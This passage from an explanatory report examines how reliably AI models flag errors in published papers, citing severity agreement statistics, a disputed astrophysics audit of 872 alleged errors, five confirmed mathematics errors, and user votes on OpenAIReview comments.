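### Judging how much an error matters

For the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker's view of severity can be compared with the researchers':

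| | Researchers: substantive | Researchers: minor |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 |

The checker and the researchers agreed on the severity of 225 of the 263 mistakes, or 86%. They would have agreed on about 57% if both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, so the checker's labels are informative. But a user who read only the reports marked substantive would have missed 24 of the 86 mistakes that the researchers considered substantive. The table also leaves out false alarms. If the checker marked those as substantive at the same rate as the real mistakes, only about two-thirds of its substantive labels would be right.

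The researchers also disagreed among themselves about severity, and one of their examples suggests why. A corollary relied on the false claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices (roughly the matrix counterpart of non-negative numbers) must also be positive semidefinite. The checker called the error minor, while the human reviewer called it substantive. The checker noted that a weaker fact, about the determinants of the matrices, does hold. The severity depends on how the paper uses the claim. The mistake is easy to repair if the corollary needs only the weaker fact, but if it needs the full property, the corollary has lost its proof.

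In another paper, on control problems, three of the four main theoretical results clearly depended on the mistaken step. The proof used a ratio between a policy that always picks one definite action and a policy that spreads its choices evenly over a continuous range. That ratio doesn't exist, because the first policy puts all its probability on a single point. Both the checker and the reviewer rated the mistake substantive.

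A reader can also find a real but harmless error and miss a more important one nearby. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts on the social network Mathstodon, describes receiving a counterexample to a lemma in a paper they had co-written. The lemma was false, but the theorem that the section was meant to prove still held. The sender had missed an earlier mistake in a key definition that appears in the statements of all the later results. theHigherGeometer suspects that the sender used AI, but doesn't know, and adds that the referee apparently missed the mistake too. A wrong definition may be noticeable only to someone who knows the right one, so it can be harder to catch than a false lemma, which has a counterexample that anyone can check.

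Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on severity. They ran OpenAIReview on strong and weak conference papers, using citations, awards and referees' scores as rough signs of quality. With GPT-5.5, the weaker paper in a pair received more comments 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 91% for comments classed as moderate and 78% for those classed as major. The figure for major comments may be lower because there are fewer of them, which would produce more ties. The strong papers still received about 16 comments each, so a long list isn't in itself a sign of a bad paper.

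### The list of 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced that an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Handmer cited about 150,000 indexed papers and an audit of 50,000. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, objected to how Handmer presented the scale of the work and to the errors themselves.

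Durrett (2026) points out in *In defense of astrophysics* that the audit screened most of the papers only for shallow signs of trouble, such as chatbot phrases, shared text, retractions and leftover "TODO" notes. This screening covered 50,269 papers and found very little. The 872 errors come from a closer look at 659 papers (the 200 most cited and 459 added in a later pass).

That works out to 1.3 major errors per paper. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed about 1.4 substantive mistakes per paper, but only among papers where their checker had already marked at least one. The comparison is rough because the fields and standards differ. Still, it would be surprising if leading astrophysics papers averaged more than one major error each. A simpler explanation is that many of the 872 reported errors are false alarms or not major.

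Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few entries about papers he already knew. The first entry on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues, which used simulations to study how the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy relates to its mass. Astronomers estimate that amount from the galaxy's light using conversion rules called calibrations, and different calibrations give different answers. According to the audit, the simulations agree with observations only because the paper mixes calibrations across different periods of cosmic history.

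Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations matched the observations, but that the evidence supported the claim and there was no error. Torrey found the audit's "correct" version of the claim barely readable and too dependent on a single calibration. The field generally avoids relying on one calibration because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey is an author of one of the papers that the audit cites against the original claim, and so had, if anything, a reason to side with the audit.

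This entry concerns how strongly to word a comparison, and specialists could reasonably differ on it. The fourth entry on the list is more definite. It concerns a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues, which claims that its method for simulating exploding stars conserves momentum exactly. According to the audit, a correction applied separately to each neighboring region breaks this conservation. Adding up the momentum that the method distributes and comparing it with the correct total should settle the question.

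Durrett concludes that many of the 872 entries are errors by the AI, and that the project has mostly made people spend time correcting them. The first entry supports this, but a few entries can't show what share of the whole list is wrong, especially when they were chosen because Torrey knew the papers. Specialists could estimate that share by checking a random sample of 50 entries. The margin of error would be at most about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a list that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong.

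### Five reports in mathematics

A much smaller check had a better result. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in the author's own research areas. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five.

One of the errors was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain maps incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the description corrected. A co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. The error was therefore real, and the model also seems to have judged its severity correctly. Some of the other reports gave counterexamples to theorems, so those theorems are false as stated.

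Five out of five is encouraging but doesn't establish high precision. If only 55% of such reports were real, five in a row would still all be real about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

The contrast with the astrophysics list is probably due partly to the subject, since a counterexample is hard to dispute, but how the two people worked may matter as much. Castillo-Ramirez had a handful of reports in a familiar field and checked each one before writing about them, while Handmer published hundreds before specialists began checking them.

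### Votes on OpenAIReview

Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and collected user votes on the comments in 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users gave 407 comments a positive vote and 283 a negative one. A language model then assigned each negative vote a likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

| Likely reason for the negative vote | Comments |
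|---|---|
| The reported problem doesn't exist | 109 |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 |
| Trivial complaint | 49 |
| Unreasonable demand for detail | 43 |
| Fault in converting the file to text | 18 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Less than half of the negative votes were for false reports, even counting the conversion faults. About a third were for trivial complaints or unreasonable demands. The 63 correct comments may also include some trivial ones, since the researchers found that some of those they checked were minor.

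These votes cover only 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%. The sample may be badly skewed because voters chose which comments to vote on, though a random sample of that size would be quite informative. Of the votes cast, 59% were positive. That is compatible with users liking about 74% of all the comments, if they were twice as likely to vote on a comment they disliked as on one they liked, or about 42%, if they were half as likely.

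Users can misjudge comments too. Most are probably researchers, but the site doesn't identify them, and an author may reject a correct criticism or accept a wrong one that sounds plausible. Clicks on the "resolve" button are also hard to interpret. Users resolved 24% of the comments they had voted for and 41% of those they had voted against, so some apparently used the button to dismiss comments.

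### What it takes to settle a report

An expert first has to open the original page and check that the paper contains what the report attributes to it. This check alone often exposes a conversion error. The expert then looks elsewhere in the paper for a definition or condition that would answer the objection. If there is none, the expert has to establish that the passage is wrong, then correct it and check which claims still hold.

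In mathematics, an error can be quick to confirm. Castillo-Ramirez gives the example of a report that a lemma fails for n = 2 and explains why. An expert can check that in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. Working out whether the main theorem still holds may take much longer than confirming the error. theHigherGeometer expects that the misdescribed definition can be repaired, but that doing so will be very fiddly.

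Checking an empirical claim may need a new analysis. In the summer of 2026, two physicists argued in *Nature* that matter is spread less evenly across the universe than cosmologists had thought, even over billions of light-years. Howlett (2026) reports in *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake* that the cosmologist Till Sawala immediately suspected the result was wrong. A preprint arguing that it was wrong appeared about two weeks later. Sawala didn't need AI to suspect a problem, but other specialists still have to judge the criticism, and the original authors may defend their analysis. For a machine-learning paper, settling the matter can mean rerunning the experiments, which SAI estimated would cost a median of about $8,900 for its ICML papers.

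The cost of a list depends on how long each report takes to check and how many turn out to be real:

expert time per real error = time per report / precision

Checking all 209 reports at ten minutes each would take about 35 hours, or nearly four hours for each of the 9 real errors. At two hours each, it would take 418 hours, or about 46 for each real error. If 27% of the reports were useful, as in the papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand, spending ten minutes on each report would take about 37 minutes per useful report.

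Bianchi and colleagues paid less than $0.50 per paper to run the model, so checking 100 papers would cost less than $50. Anyone can now produce a long list of alleged errors for less than an hour of an expert's time costs, and the authors or other specialists in the field often have to check it.

Some of that checking is repeated. Ruiz-Medina and ChatGPT independently found the same mistake in Theorem 17, and a later reader might well find it again. Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing which ones somebody has confirmed or fixed. Such a record would be just as useful for false alarms, because an expert who had refuted one could spare the next reader the work.
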